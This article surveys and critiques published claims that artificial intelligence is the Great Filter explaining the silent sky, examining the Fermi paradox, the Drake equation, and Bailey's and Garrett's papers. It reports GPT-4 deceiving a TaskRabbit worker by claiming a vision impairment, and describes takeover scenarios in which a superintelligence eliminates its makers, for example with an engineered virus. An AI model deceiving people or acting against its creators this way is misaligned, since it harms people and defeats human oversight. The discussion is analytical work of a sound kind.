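# Published proposals that artificial intelligence is the Great Filter

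## The silent sky and the Great Filter

The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from becoming lasting life that expands visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson named it in *The Great Filter* (1998) while trying to explain why the sky looks empty. Several writers in astronomy, security studies and popular science have since proposed that artificial intelligence is the filter, or the largest part of it. On their account, each technical civilization builds AI and is destroyed by it, so astronomers on Earth find nobody. The best-known version is a 2024 paper by the astronomer Michael Garrett, which puts the lifetime of technical civilizations at 100 to 200 years. These proposals share what can be called the AI filter claim, that AI is the main reason technical civilizations do not last or are not visible.

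### Fermi's question

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his companions where everybody was, meaning visitors from other stars. He never published anything on the subject. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) draws on letters that the three surviving witnesses wrote in the 1980s. One of them, Herbert York, recalled Fermi explaining the lack of visitors by suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, that it might never be worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to attempt it. The claim that AI is the Great Filter derives from the last of these explanations.

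The stronger argument now named after Fermi came later. Michael Hart reasoned in 1975 that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would have colonized it by now, and that since they are not here, they do not exist. Frank Tipler extended the argument in 1980 by replacing living colonists with artificially intelligent machines. He calculated that a self-replicating probe of roughly human intelligence could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of his day.

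Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in a million years, which leaves time for 4,500 crossings in the Earth's 4.5 billion years. A single travelling civilization could therefore have reached the Earth. They still reject Hart's and Tipler's conclusion, because nobody has searched systematically for probes or for traces of past visits. Gray objects to the word "paradox" because the argument assumes, without proof, that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly and include the Earth, and that they would then stay for millions of years. A reply, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), argues that the history of the name doesn't affect whether the problem is real, and that progress in astrobiology has made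 the problem worse.

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the belief that technical civilizations should be common and old enough for astronomers to have noticed them, and the fact that astronomers have so far found no confirmed sign of technology beyond Earth. That absence of signs is called the Great Silence. Hanson treats the two names as equivalent, while Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, use "Fermi paradox" only for the lack of visitors to Earth and "Great Silence" for the lack of signs elsewhere.

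### Two absences of very different weight

A technosignature is an observable effect of technology. Most searches have looked for radio signals, but Vidal and colleagues also catalogue industrial gases in a planet's atmosphere, city lights on its night side, large structures that dim a star as they pass in front of it, probes in the Solar System, and the waste heat of enormous machines. Some of these signs could long outlast the civilization that produced them. Carbon tetrafluoride, for example, a by-product of aluminium smelting, stays in an atmosphere for about 50,000 years. For the larger signs, astronomers use a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilizations by the energy they command. A Type I civilization commands the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy.

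"The silence" refers to at least two observations, though proposals about AI often treat it as one. Astronomers have detected no artificial radio signals, and they see no colonization or engineering on the scale of whole galaxies. These absences are not equally informative.

The radio silence is weak evidence of anything, because the search has barely begun. The window for telescopes on the ground runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz. By Gray's count, surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of it, and targeted searches of 800 stars had covered 2 gigahertz. Most surveys listened to each position for only minutes. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) repeats a 2010 estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues, who also counted sensitivity, timing and types of signal. If everything worth searching were the Earth's oceans, astronomers had sampled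 between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres. The range is wide because nobody knows how long a transmitter lasts, and Tarter's group allowed for anything from 100 years to three billion. If civilizations die within a century or two of learning to transmit, as Garrett proposes, the right figure is close to 0.07 millilitres. Mills and colleagues note that most people who do this work do not find their lack of success puzzling.

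It is harder to attribute the absence of galaxy-scale engineering to a lack of searching. Whatever a civilization does with starlight, the energy ends up as heat, and machinery at a few hundred kelvin (room temperature is about 300) glows in the mid-infrared. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used a space telescope's infrared measurements of 19,617 nearby galaxies to set an upper limit on the waste heat from each. The typical limit was 1.7 to 2.9 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, depending on the temperature of the waste heat. They then applied the standard rule that if a search of N objects finds nothing, the true share is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. They concluded that at most 0.016 percent of nearby galaxies can be turning a fifth or more of a Milky Way's starlight into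 waste heat at about 300 kelvin.

That limit has gaps. Warm dust looks much like warm machinery, and for a handful of very dusty galaxies the limit exceeds the entire output of a galaxy like the Milky Way, so it rules out nothing. The study also covers only temperatures from 150 to 600 kelvin. Microwave data already count against galaxy-wide systems far colder than 100 kelvin, but the question is open for systems around individual stars. *Slysh haloes* (2026) proposes that mature technology might consist of large-scale cold computing, whose heat would show at submillimetre wavelengths, and reports that nobody has yet looked for it around the nearest stars. A modest civilization or machine could therefore have escaped every search so far, but a nearby Type III civilization could not have unless it gave off almost no heat at warm temperatures.

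If civilizations that send radio signals die out early, few are transmitting at any moment, and we would expect radio silence. But this may not explain the absence of alien spacecraft, because some of those civilizations could have launched craft that kept going after they died out.

### Hanson's chain of steps

Hanson's argument starts from the missing engineering and colonization. He lists the steps between dead matter and a visible universe-wide expansion, without claiming that the list is complete:

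1. The right star system, with organic material
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells, such as bacteria
4. More complex single cells
5. Reproduction by sex
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Big-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonization explosion

Hanson's ninth and last step is an expansion too wide for any single disaster, such as a supernova, to end. He expects such an expansion to be visible, because colonists would build solar collectors out of asteroids, enclose stars, and perhaps take stars apart. Yet astronomers explain the stars and galaxies they see very well with ordinary physics, without any role for life. Hanson concludes that no civilization whose expansion could have reached us by now ever got to step nine. Since the visible universe has some billion trillion stars, at least one step must be far less likely than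 it looks.

Hanson gives an evolutionary reason to expect civilizations to expand. Only a few members of a species need to try an empty niche, and whatever reproduces most comes to dominate, so a civilization can expand even if most of it stays at home. He therefore dismisses the view of some astronomers that advanced societies grow peaceful and lose interest in growth. If this happened to a substantial fraction of civilizations, it would explain only a small part of the filter, and it would have to happen to nearly all of them to explain most of it.

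Hanson shows that eleven steps could make up the whole filter if each let through an average of one case in a hundred, or one in 10²² overall. He then considers a catastrophe at our stage, such as nuclear war, that only one world in a million survives. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, and it would still account for only six of the twenty-two factors of ten. He guesses that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence.

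### Early and late filters

An early filter is one that lies mostly before humanity's present stage, and a late filter lies mostly after it. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, put the choice in one line. Let N be the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p the probability that such a planet produces a civilization at our level, and q the probability that this civilization goes on to become visible across the universe. The silence means that

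$$N p q$$

is not a very large number. Since N is enormous, p or q must be tiny, or both must be small. An early filter is a small p. A late filter is a small q, and the AI filter claim is a claim about q.

Discovering life elsewhere would therefore be a bad sign for our future. If researchers found life on Mars that had arisen independently, p would look larger, and q would have to be smaller to keep the product down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Where Are They?* and writes that a late filter would lie somewhere in the coming millennia or decades. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) places a late filter anywhere between our present technology and the settlement of a galaxy, and adds that the filter may consist of several improbable steps. The argument allows for both early and late barriers.

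Mills and colleagues challenge the case for an early filter. Biologists usually infer that steps such as the origin of complex cells were improbable because they seem to have happened only once on Earth. But a step may look unique because other lineages that took it died out, or because the first lineage to take it left no room for a second. Human-like life may then be a probable outcome that had to wait for the planet's surface to become hospitable. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative rather than a refutation, and they suggest that it undermines the Great Filter too. That suggestion seems wrong, because Hanson infers the size of the filter from the empty sky. If the past steps turn out to be easy, the filter remains and more of it lies ahead.

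### The Drake equation

Garrett and others state their case with a different tool. Frank Drake wrote his equation to structure a meeting on extraterrestrial intelligence at Green Bank in 1961:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy now sending detectable signals (a different N from the count of planets above). The factors are:

- R\*, the rate at which stars form in the Galaxy
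- f_p, the fraction of those stars that have planets
- n_e, the average number of planets suitable for life in each such system
- f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears
- f_i, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence appears
- f_c, the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology
- L, the number of years for which a civilization stays detectable

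N, the number of civilizations broadcasting, is proportional to L, their lifetime, so halving L halves N. This makes L the natural term for representing a catastrophe, whether nuclear war or AI. Hanson observes that for every earlier stage the equation includes the chance of reaching the next one, but for our stage it includes only the time until the civilization disappears, and assumes that nothing comes back afterwards.

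Vidal and colleagues also object that the equation covers only civilizations that stay on one planet and send messages, with no term for colonies or for artefacts left behind. A single civilization that spread between stars could outweigh all the others. They therefore redefine L as the average lifetime of any technosignature, which can outlast the species that made it.

### Three terms from the study of AI

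A superintelligence, often abbreviated ASI, is a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability in practically every field, including research, engineering and strategy. The definition does not specify what goals it would have.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with the interests of its makers. Older forum texts call it "unfriendly AI" or UFAI. The conflict can come from a badly specified goal, or from training that instils a goal close to the intended one but not the same. The makers of a weak system can correct it or switch it off, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to prevent both.

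Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that runs a steelworks both need energy and materials, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. This is the usual reason for thinking that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous whatever its particular goal, and the same reasoning suggests that it would seek resources from asteroids and nearby stars. But the thesis describes a tendency, and an AI with a small goal that it can complete quickly has little use for another solar system.

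### What the filter has to stop

The colonists in Hanson's chain need not be biological. He thinks self-reproducing machine intelligences that weigh less than a kilogram, whether artificial or copied from human minds, are possible within a few centuries. He also says ecological collapse can explain the silent sky only if it happens before a species can leave its biology behind, for instance through machine intelligence, because its successors could then continue without the biosphere.

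An AI could therefore destroy its makers without stopping expansion from their planet. If the AI then breaks down because nobody is left to repair the power stations, nothing more leaves the planet, and the AI has acted as a filter. But if it keeps the power stations running and sends probes to neighbouring stars, which send out more probes, the planet still reaches step nine.

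## From an entry in lists to a published thesis: the claim before 2024

For most of its history, the claim that AI is the Great Filter was an entry in lists of possible answers to the Fermi paradox, and hardly anyone defended it. Garrett's 2024 paper cites two earlier proposals, but only one, by Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University, makes the claim.

### A claim without advocates

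*Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001), an essay on KurzweilAI.net, assumes that intelligent life is common and describes an "intimate link" between the creation of massive artificial intelligence and the answer to Fermi's paradox. AI could explain the paradox without destroying anyone, since the machines might have no interest in being noticed.

A year later, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed machine intelligence, along with nanotechnology and nuclear holocaust, among the ways humanity might come to an end. Such a danger would explain the silence only if it also struck nearly every other civilization and left nothing we could see.

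In 2012 Gregory Lewis posted *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* on LessWrong, a forum where many participants regarded AI as the main threat to human survival. He also put it on his own site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). Lewis argued that unfriendly AI can't be the filter because we should be able to see such an AI.

In the comments, one participant welcomed the post as a correction to people who think AI would make a good filter and therefore worry more about AI. Another asked who these people were, since they knew of no writer who had made the argument. They found it "pretty absurd on its face" because it would still have to explain why all robotic civilizations, rather than all biological ones, declined to colonize the Galaxy. The first participant conceded that they had found plenty of refutations on a mailing list and various blogs but nobody who held the view.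 They had assumed that an argument people kept refuting must have supporters.

A third participant then offered two examples. The futurist George Dvorsky had written about machine intelligence as an answer to the Fermi paradox, and Wikipedia's article on the paradox listed "a badly programmed super-intelligence" as a possible cause. Someone replied that the idea certainly appeared in "exhaustive laundry lists" of explanations, and that Dvorsky had covered many of these, including very dubious ones.

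According to one commenter, people at the Singularity Institute, an organization devoted to the dangers of AI, also rejected the claim. The standard belief there was that a hostile AI makes the silence harder to explain. Another comment suggests that outsiders may have misunderstood this position because they assumed anyone afraid of AI would welcome an argument that made it look more dangerous.

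This was a conversation on one forum rather than a survey of the literature, and nobody in it mentioned the 2001 essay. But the participants followed the subject closely and would probably have known of a serious defender of the idea. It seems to have gained some supporters since, judging by the titles of later posts that link to the thread, such as "AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox" (2016) and "AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox" (May 2023).

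### The papers behind Garrett's citation

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) cites references 17 and 18 as recent proposals that AI is a great filter. Reference 17 is Bailey's paper. Garrett's reference list has two entries numbered 18. One is a standard AI textbook, which he evidently uses for a definition in the next sentence, so the second proposal must be the other, a short conference paper by Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University.

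Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, supposes that a non-human intelligence is alive in our region of space and sending radio signals, neither hiding from us nor trying to reach us. Without claiming that AI destroys anyone, he gives two reasons why we might have missed it.

The first is about meaning. Bennett uses a theory of language in which we work out what others mean by assuming they see the world roughly as we do and asking what aim would explain their behaviour. This works between creatures with similar needs and experiences. An intelligence with very different needs might send signals about things humans are not disposed to notice.

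The second reason is compression, which shortens a message by removing its patterns, since any pattern allows a shorter description. The limit is the message's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce it. A message compressed that far has no patterns left, so without the right decoder it looks like random noise. A civilization that wanted to transmit efficiently would have good reason to compress heavily, and we might mistake its traffic for static.

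Bennett infers from this that a highly capable AI would also form very compressed representations of the world, so we might be unable to follow its reasons. He suggests that we might have to impair it deliberately to control it. He mentions the destruction of humans only once, in a parenthesis, as an example of something an AI might do for reasons we could not understand.

Bennett's explanation of the Fermi paradox competes with Garrett's. Garrett's requires the lifetime L in the Drake equation to be short, so that few civilizations are transmitting at any time. On Bennett's account, L could be millions of years and the Galaxy could be full of transmitters. His explanation also covers only the radio silence, since the compression that disguises messages would not hide the waste heat of a galaxy-wide civilization. Garrett's citation therefore leads to only one earlier argument for the claim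 that AI is the Great Filter.

### Bailey's argument from the Copernican principle

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) addresses intelligence professionals who have to decide which global risks to take most seriously. Bailey chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University and has worked on AI programmes for the Department of Defense. Futurism reported on the paper in *Filter This* before it had been peer reviewed.

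He argues by elimination that the filter is technology that is hard to control, above all AI. He rules out natural disasters and the difficulty of getting life started, and concludes that intelligent beings must bring the filter on themselves. He considers climate change and nuclear war poor candidates.

Bailey begins with the Drake equation. Astronomers have found many more Earth-like planets than people expected when Drake wrote it, which raises the number of civilizations we should be able to observe, yet we observe none. The Rare Earth hypothesis explains this by proposing that planets able to produce intelligent life are so rare that we are probably the only intelligent species in the Galaxy. Bailey thinks this violates the Copernican principle that we should treat the Earth as typical of its class unless we have evidence that it is special. He makes the same objection to Hanson's version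 of the filter, since a wildly improbable past step would make the Earth an outlier among Earth-like planets.

This is the most important step in the paper, and it fails. Whether life begins on one suitable planet in a trillion or on half of them, everyone who wonders how common life is will live on a planet where it began. We therefore can't infer from the existence of life on Earth which case is real. Earth can be entirely typical of planets with astronomers and still be very rare among planets as a whole, which is consistent with the Copernican principle.

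Planet counts don't support Bailey's argument either. He writes that the Kepler space telescope's discoveries have largely validated the principle, but those discoveries are of rocky planets at the right distance from their stars. They raise the number of places where life could start, and so the total size of the filter, but they don't show in what fraction of those places life did start.

Bailey seems to want to avoid the problem by rewording the filter as an event that usually prevents intelligent life from emerging, rather than an improbable step that life must take. He calls the two versions logically equivalent, but also says that only the step version suffers from anthropic bias (the distortion from being able to observe only what is compatible with our existence). These claims contradict each other, because a step that life takes on one planet in a million is the same as an obstacle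 that stops it on all but one in a million, and the planet that gets through is an outlier either way. The new wording also excludes AI, since intelligent life has to emerge before it can build one. To include AI, he needs the broader version from his opening page, in which the event prevents life from expanding through the cosmos.

He gives three separate reasons for thinking that life starts easily: complex systems tend to settle into stable states that cannot be predicted from their starting conditions, thermodynamics favours living systems, and organisms on Earth thrive in places that biologists once considered uninhabitable. The first two are much too general to yield a probability. The third shows how far life can adapt once it exists, but not how often it begins. His argument is stronger when he makes the same point about simple life on Jupiter's moon Europa that Bostrom makes about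 life on Mars.

### The Doomsday calculation

Bailey uses the philosopher John Leslie's Doomsday argument to show that the filter may still be ahead. If all humans who will ever live were lined up in order of birth, you would be at about number 60 billion. In one possible future, a catastrophe limits the total to 100 billion people. In the other, humanity leaves the Earth and the total reaches 10¹⁸. If you first thought the two futures equally likely, your place in the line should make you think the catastrophe more likely, because being so near the front of the longer line would be a remarkable coincidence.

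Bailey takes 60 billion divided by the total as the probability of such a place. That gives 0.6 for the short future. For the long one he gets 0.0006, and the probability of expansion comes out as

$$\frac{0.0006 \times 0.5}{0.0006 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.001$$

But 0.0006 is 60 billion divided by 10¹⁴, not by the 10¹⁸ he has just stated. With 10¹⁸, the probability of expansion falls to about one in ten million, so correcting the error makes his argument look stronger.

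The problem is in the reasoning, not the arithmetic. He acknowledges one well-known objection, that nobody knows which observers belong in the line. Another comes from the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours hypotheses with more observers like oneself. The long future has ten million times as many people as the short one, so under SIA it starts out ten million times more likely. This exactly cancels the penalty for being near the front and makes the two futures equally likely again.

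Only the self-indication assumption (SIA) could save Bailey's Copernican step, because it favours a universe in which planets with observers are common. Without it, he has no answer to the objection that observers find themselves on living planets however rare those planets are. But accepting SIA would mean giving up the Doomsday argument.

The Doomsday argument does not involve AI or aliens, and its conclusion would be the same in a universe with only one planet. It also counts only humans, so a future in which machines replace us and fill the Galaxy is as much a doomsday as one in which nuclear war leaves nothing alive.

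### Natural disasters

Bailey's treatment of asteroids and volcanoes starts with a sound point. We estimate how often huge impacts happen from the craters they left, but no observer will ever find the crater of an impact that prevented observers from existing. He takes a model from the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Let C be a global catastrophe at some point in the past, E the existence of humans, and Q the probability that humans come to exist despite the catastrophe. If humans are certain to exist when no catastrophe happens, then

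$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{Q \, P(C)}{1 - P(C) + Q \, P(C)} \le P(C)$$

If the catastrophe had an even chance of happening and humans had a one in ten chance of surviving it, only about 9 percent of the worlds with humans on them would have the catastrophe in their past. Someone who estimated the risk from the geological record of such a world would put it at 9 percent, when it was actually 50 percent.

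So natural catastrophes may be more frequent than they look, which should make them better candidates for the Great Filter. Bailey instead concludes that they are less likely to be the filter, because their true probability is higher than we would normally estimate. He gives no further reason, and there is no obvious one.

He also cites a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which puts the risk of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, a civilization has a better than 98 percent chance of surviving two centuries, so natural disasters are very unlikely to be what kills civilizations soon after they invent radio.

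This doesn't show that the filter is man-made, because the study concerns the extinction of a species that already exists. It has no bearing on how hard it is for chemistry to produce a living cell or for cells to become complex. Even for disasters, the upper limit allows a large risk over the time that evolution needs. A species that faced a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have roughly one chance in 100,000 of lasting a million years. The real risk may be far lower, but the limit can't establish that. Bailey comes close to admitting this in a footnote, which explains that the estimate assumes a constant rate of disasters, while the early Solar System was more violent, so the point holds only for the present window of time.

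The argument by elimination has already failed by this stage, because the paper does not rule out an improbable origin of life or of complex cells. Either would explain the silence without involving technology.

### Climate change and nuclear war

Even if civilizations destroy themselves, as Bailey claims, he still has to show that AI is the cause. He sets aside climate change because he thinks a Great Filter must happen too fast for an intelligent species to respond, and climate change gives decades of warning.

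It is not clear why a filter has to be fast. A civilization can see a problem coming and still fail to solve it, and he says the question is whether we will act. AI might not be fast enough to meet his test either. He ends the paper by proposing a moratorium on some AI research, which makes sense only if there is still time to respond.

He considers nuclear war more dangerous but also unlikely to be the filter. Humanity survived two world wars and the Cold War. Stockpiles have been shrinking, nuclear powers hold back for fear of retaliation, and the weapons require expertise and materials that governments can control, at least in theory.

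Some of this is reasonable, since nuclear weapons are harder to copy than software. But the selection effect he explained a few pages earlier weakens the argument from our survival. Had the Cold War ended in extinction, nobody would be here to observe it, so our survival should reassure us less than it seems to. The other considerations concern politics on Earth over the last eighty years, and other species might have had more weapons or less fear. Hanson's point that even a very deadly war would make up only a small part of the filter is a better reason for doubt, and it applies to AI as well.

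After these two candidates, Bailey goes straight to emerging technologies that are difficult to control, "such as artificial intelligence". He doesn't discuss engineered diseases, which seem to fit the description equally well, or self-replicating nanotechnology, a candidate in the 2012 forum post. He refers readers to Leslie for a longer list of possible filters, and eliminating two items from a long list is not enough to single out a third.

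### AI as a second species

The last part of Bailey's case is about AI itself, starting with how little anyone understands it. In his example, a prompt for the opposite of Marlon Brando in DALL-E 2, a program that generates images from text, led to pictures of a disfigured woman whom her discoverer called Loab. Bailey grants that image generators are harmless in themselves, but he worries about unexpected behaviour in systems that can act.

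He then distinguishes the goals designers give a system from the goals the system pursues, which he calls agentic goals. Agentic goals can change, and they can differ from what the designers wanted. He cites OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4, then newly released, as evidence. The model hired a worker through the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

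The episode shows that a model could deceive someone to achieve a goal. It is weaker evidence that the model had goals of its own, because it lied to complete its task in a safety test. Bailey also quotes a median forecast of 2032 for artificial general intelligence from the prediction site Metaculus, and notes that the date kept getting closer. Both pieces of evidence date from 2023, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and later models.

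This part centres on the second species argument, which Bailey takes from Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). The argument is that humans control the Earth because they are its most intelligent species. Advanced AI would in effect be a second intelligent species, and if it became more intelligent than us, it would take over our position. Bailey cites the Neanderthals as a precedent, since modern humans interbred with them, killed them and possibly ate them, and he suggests that there may be room for only one dominant species.

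Bailey uses two theses from Bostrom to argue that a machine could come into conflict with others even without the urge to fight over territory that evolution gave humans. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine need not want what we want. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still tend to seek resources and power, which a machine can often gain only at someone else's expense. An AI that can improve its own code could also become better at making further improvements, and so surpass humans very quickly.

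This is a fair summary of a serious argument, and it is the best part of the paper. The argument's conclusion is that humans could lose control of their future. Orthogonality alone shows only that this is possible, since it allows friendly goals as readily as hostile ones. The Neanderthals are a single case, involving two closely related kinds of human. Most of the support comes from instrumental convergence, which gives a reason to expect conflict even when nobody built the machine to be hostile.

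But to show that AI is a Great Filter, Bailey must also show that nothing visible comes after AI displaces its makers. The second species argument supports the opposite conclusion, since modern humans went on to settle most of the planet after displacing the Neanderthals. Bailey even suggests that AIs may be moving through space and destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves.

Bailey admits that there is currently no astrobiological evidence for his thesis. He says that finding an artificial intelligence elsewhere, with no sign of the biological species that came before it, would count in its favour. Such a discovery would suggest that AIs outlive their makers, but it would also end the silence that the filter is supposed to explain.

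## Garrett's 2024 argument, premise by premise

Garrett makes the same claim as Bailey but reaches it by comparing how fast two technologies advance and putting the result into the Drake equation. He is a radio astronomer who holds the Sir Bernard Lovell chair of astrophysics at the University of Manchester, and directed the university's Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics when the paper came out. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow around the same time, according to the University of Manchester's *Outstanding Manchester scientist elected as Fellow of the Royal Society* (2024). He is also prominent in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The University of Manchester's *Beyond Disclosure Day* (2026) describes how he led an international revision of the rules for announcing a detection.

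Garrett wrote the paper for the 2023 International Astronautical Congress and published it in June 2024 in the journal *Acta Astronautica* (volume 219, pages 731 to 735). Much of the five-page paper concerns AI on Earth.

### The premises

Garrett starts by assuming that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way. His case then has four steps:

1. Every technical civilization develops AI early in its history, and later superintelligence.
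2. AI advances faster than the settlement of other planets.
3. AI can end a civilization that still lives on a single planet.
4. Nearly all technical civilizations therefore end within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable.

Garrett's argument depends heavily on its opening assumption, which sets aside the simplest rival explanation of the silence, that civilizations are very rare. Bailey at least tried to rule that explanation out.

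The only evidence for the first premise is humanity. Any species with advanced engineering would plausibly find computers useful and go on to build machines that learn. Garrett says that all biological civilizations will face this shift and that probably all of them will badly misjudge its effects. But his figure of 100 to 200 years also requires AI to come soon after radio, as it did on Earth, and nobody can tell from one example whether that is typical. A species that had radio for 2,000 years before it built a computer would be detectable for all of that time.

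### AI against settlement

Garrett defends the second premise by arguing that the two technologies face different obstacles. AI is mostly a problem of computation and information, and in theory it can improve itself with almost no physical constraints. Space travel is constrained by limited energy, the strength of materials and a harsh environment. Colonists would also face unsolved medical problems, and nobody knows how to govern several planets. Garrett cites predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but he expects a self-sustaining settlement to take many decades and possibly centuries.

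Garrett exaggerates the contrast a little. Computation also needs factories and power stations, and in a later paper he lists thermodynamic limits on its growth. He also says AI is likely to be a key tool for the breakthroughs that settlement needs, so the two technologies are not independent. If AI becomes very useful well before it becomes dangerous, it could speed up settlement enough to change the result. The premise is still a reasonable guess for a species like ours, because self-sufficient colonies need a great deal of physical construction no matter how good the designs are.

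AI is clearly ahead of space settlement in 2026, though nobody has yet built a superintelligence or a settlement on another planet. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of the tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

### Nuclear war at machine speed

Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilization, which differ in what survives. One is a war that begins before any AI is superintelligent. Rival groups turn AI into a weapon to outdo each other, and because it makes decisions so quickly, a conflict can escalate far beyond what either side intended. If armed forces have built AI into autonomous weapons and real-time defence systems, the result could be a global thermonuclear war that destroys both the AI and its makers.

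Garrett's article for general readers in The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, describes only this ending in any detail. Governments might let it happen, he writes, because people already hand over power to capable systems that do useful work faster than humans can, and because states hesitate to regulate military AI that gives them a tactical advantage.

In this scenario, nuclear weapons destroy a civilization, and AI makes their use more likely. Bailey judged nuclear war an unlikely filter, so Garrett's argument requires AI to raise the risk greatly. AI could raise it somewhat, since a crisis that unfolds in minutes leaves less time to back down. But the scenario also requires nearly every civilization to build enough nuclear weapons to destroy itself and then let AI help decide when to fire them.

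For the argument to work, the war must also end technological civilization permanently. If a few million people survived and their descendants rebuilt radio transmitters 3,000 years later, the planet would become detectable again, perhaps many times over a long enough period. Garrett doesn't discuss recovery. This ending helps his argument because it leaves no machines that could transmit or travel.

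### A superintelligence that removes its makers

The other ending comes after AI has surpassed its makers. Garrett grants that ordinary AI may need a biological civilization to keep it running, but he finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. It would change too quickly for humans to oversee, and the consequences would be unlikely to suit biological interests. Because living things use a lot of energy and space, a superintelligence "focused on computational efficiency" might regard them as a nuisance and eliminate them, for instance by engineering and releasing a highly infectious and fatal virus.

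Garrett considers whether merging with AI could save the biological species that created it. Brain-computer interfaces might benefit the biological partner, but he doubts that an AI would see any long-term advantage in being part of a hybrid, because biological bodies need complex maintenance, process information slowly and decline quickly in harsh environments.

Garrett assumes that the AI would be concerned with efficiency but does not explain why most superintelligences would be. Instrumental convergence would have given him a more general argument, but even that would show only that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous. To conclude that nearly every civilization would fail to align its machines, Garrett relies on how hard he expects regulation to be on Earth.

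This ending also raises a problem for Garrett's calculation, because he uses the same short L for it as for a nuclear war that destroys everything. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, warns that people sometimes mistake L, which counts only the years of detectable signals, for a civilization's total lifetime. The nuclear war ends the signals, but a virus that kills the AI's makers ends them only if the surviving AI stops transmitting, and Garrett notes that such machines would be well suited to spreading through the Galaxy.

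The third premise applies only to civilizations on one planet because Garrett thinks colonies could survive a disaster at home and learn from it. This is more plausible for a nuclear war than for a hostile superintelligence, which might reach the colonies through their communications. But if colonies offered no protection, AI would threaten civilizations of any size, so this weakness doesn't count against his proposal that AI is the filter.

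### Where 100 to 200 years comes from

Garrett reasons that if AI disasters happen before a civilization can settle other planets, its lifetime, L, must be about 100 to 200 years, roughly the time he expects between developing radio and settling other planets. He does not derive this figure in detail.

Garrett's figures for the typical lifetime of a civilization vary. The paper's abstract gives less than 200 years, and its conclusion mentions both "a few hundred years" and 100 to 200 years. In The Conversation, he says it might be less than 100 years. He counts 80 years from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence. Counting from about 1930, when powerful broadcasts from Earth began, would give about 110 years.

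These differences matter little to the argument, since every version makes L tiny by astronomical standards. It matters more that every version is based on one planet whose history is unfinished. The date of 2040 is a forecast, and the disaster that is supposed to follow has not happened on Earth or, as far as we know, anywhere else.

### The calculation

Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He groups the other six factors in two sets of three:

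$$N = (R_* \, f_p \, n_e) \times (f_l \, f_i \, f_c) \times L \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01 \, L$$

With L between 100 and 200 years, N comes out at 1 to 2 civilizations transmitting in the Galaxy now.

The 0.1 for the astronomical factors means that one habitable planet forms in the Galaxy every ten years. Garrett takes it from Prantzos, who starts from an average of about eight new stars a year over the Galaxy's history. About a tenth of them have a suitable mass. Heavier stars burn out before intelligence can evolve, and habitable planets around much lighter ones would orbit so close that one side always faced the star. Surveys suggest that up to a fifth of Sun-like stars have a planet of roughly Earth's size in a roughly Earth-like orbit. Multiplying these three figures gives 0.16 a year, which Prantzos rounds to 0.1. He calls the share of stars with such planets rather optimistic,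 but he also leaves out the numerous small red stars, and including them would raise the total by a factor of 10 to 20. An error of that size would be minor compared with the uncertainty in the biology.

The 0.1 for the biological and technical factors is the product of three fractions. If they were equal, each would be about 0.46, so life would appear on nearly half of all habitable planets, intelligence on nearly half of those, and detectable technology on nearly half of those. Garrett acknowledges that 0.1 is a highly optimistic assumption, common among astronomers, and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Prantzos points out that nothing sets a lower limit on this product.

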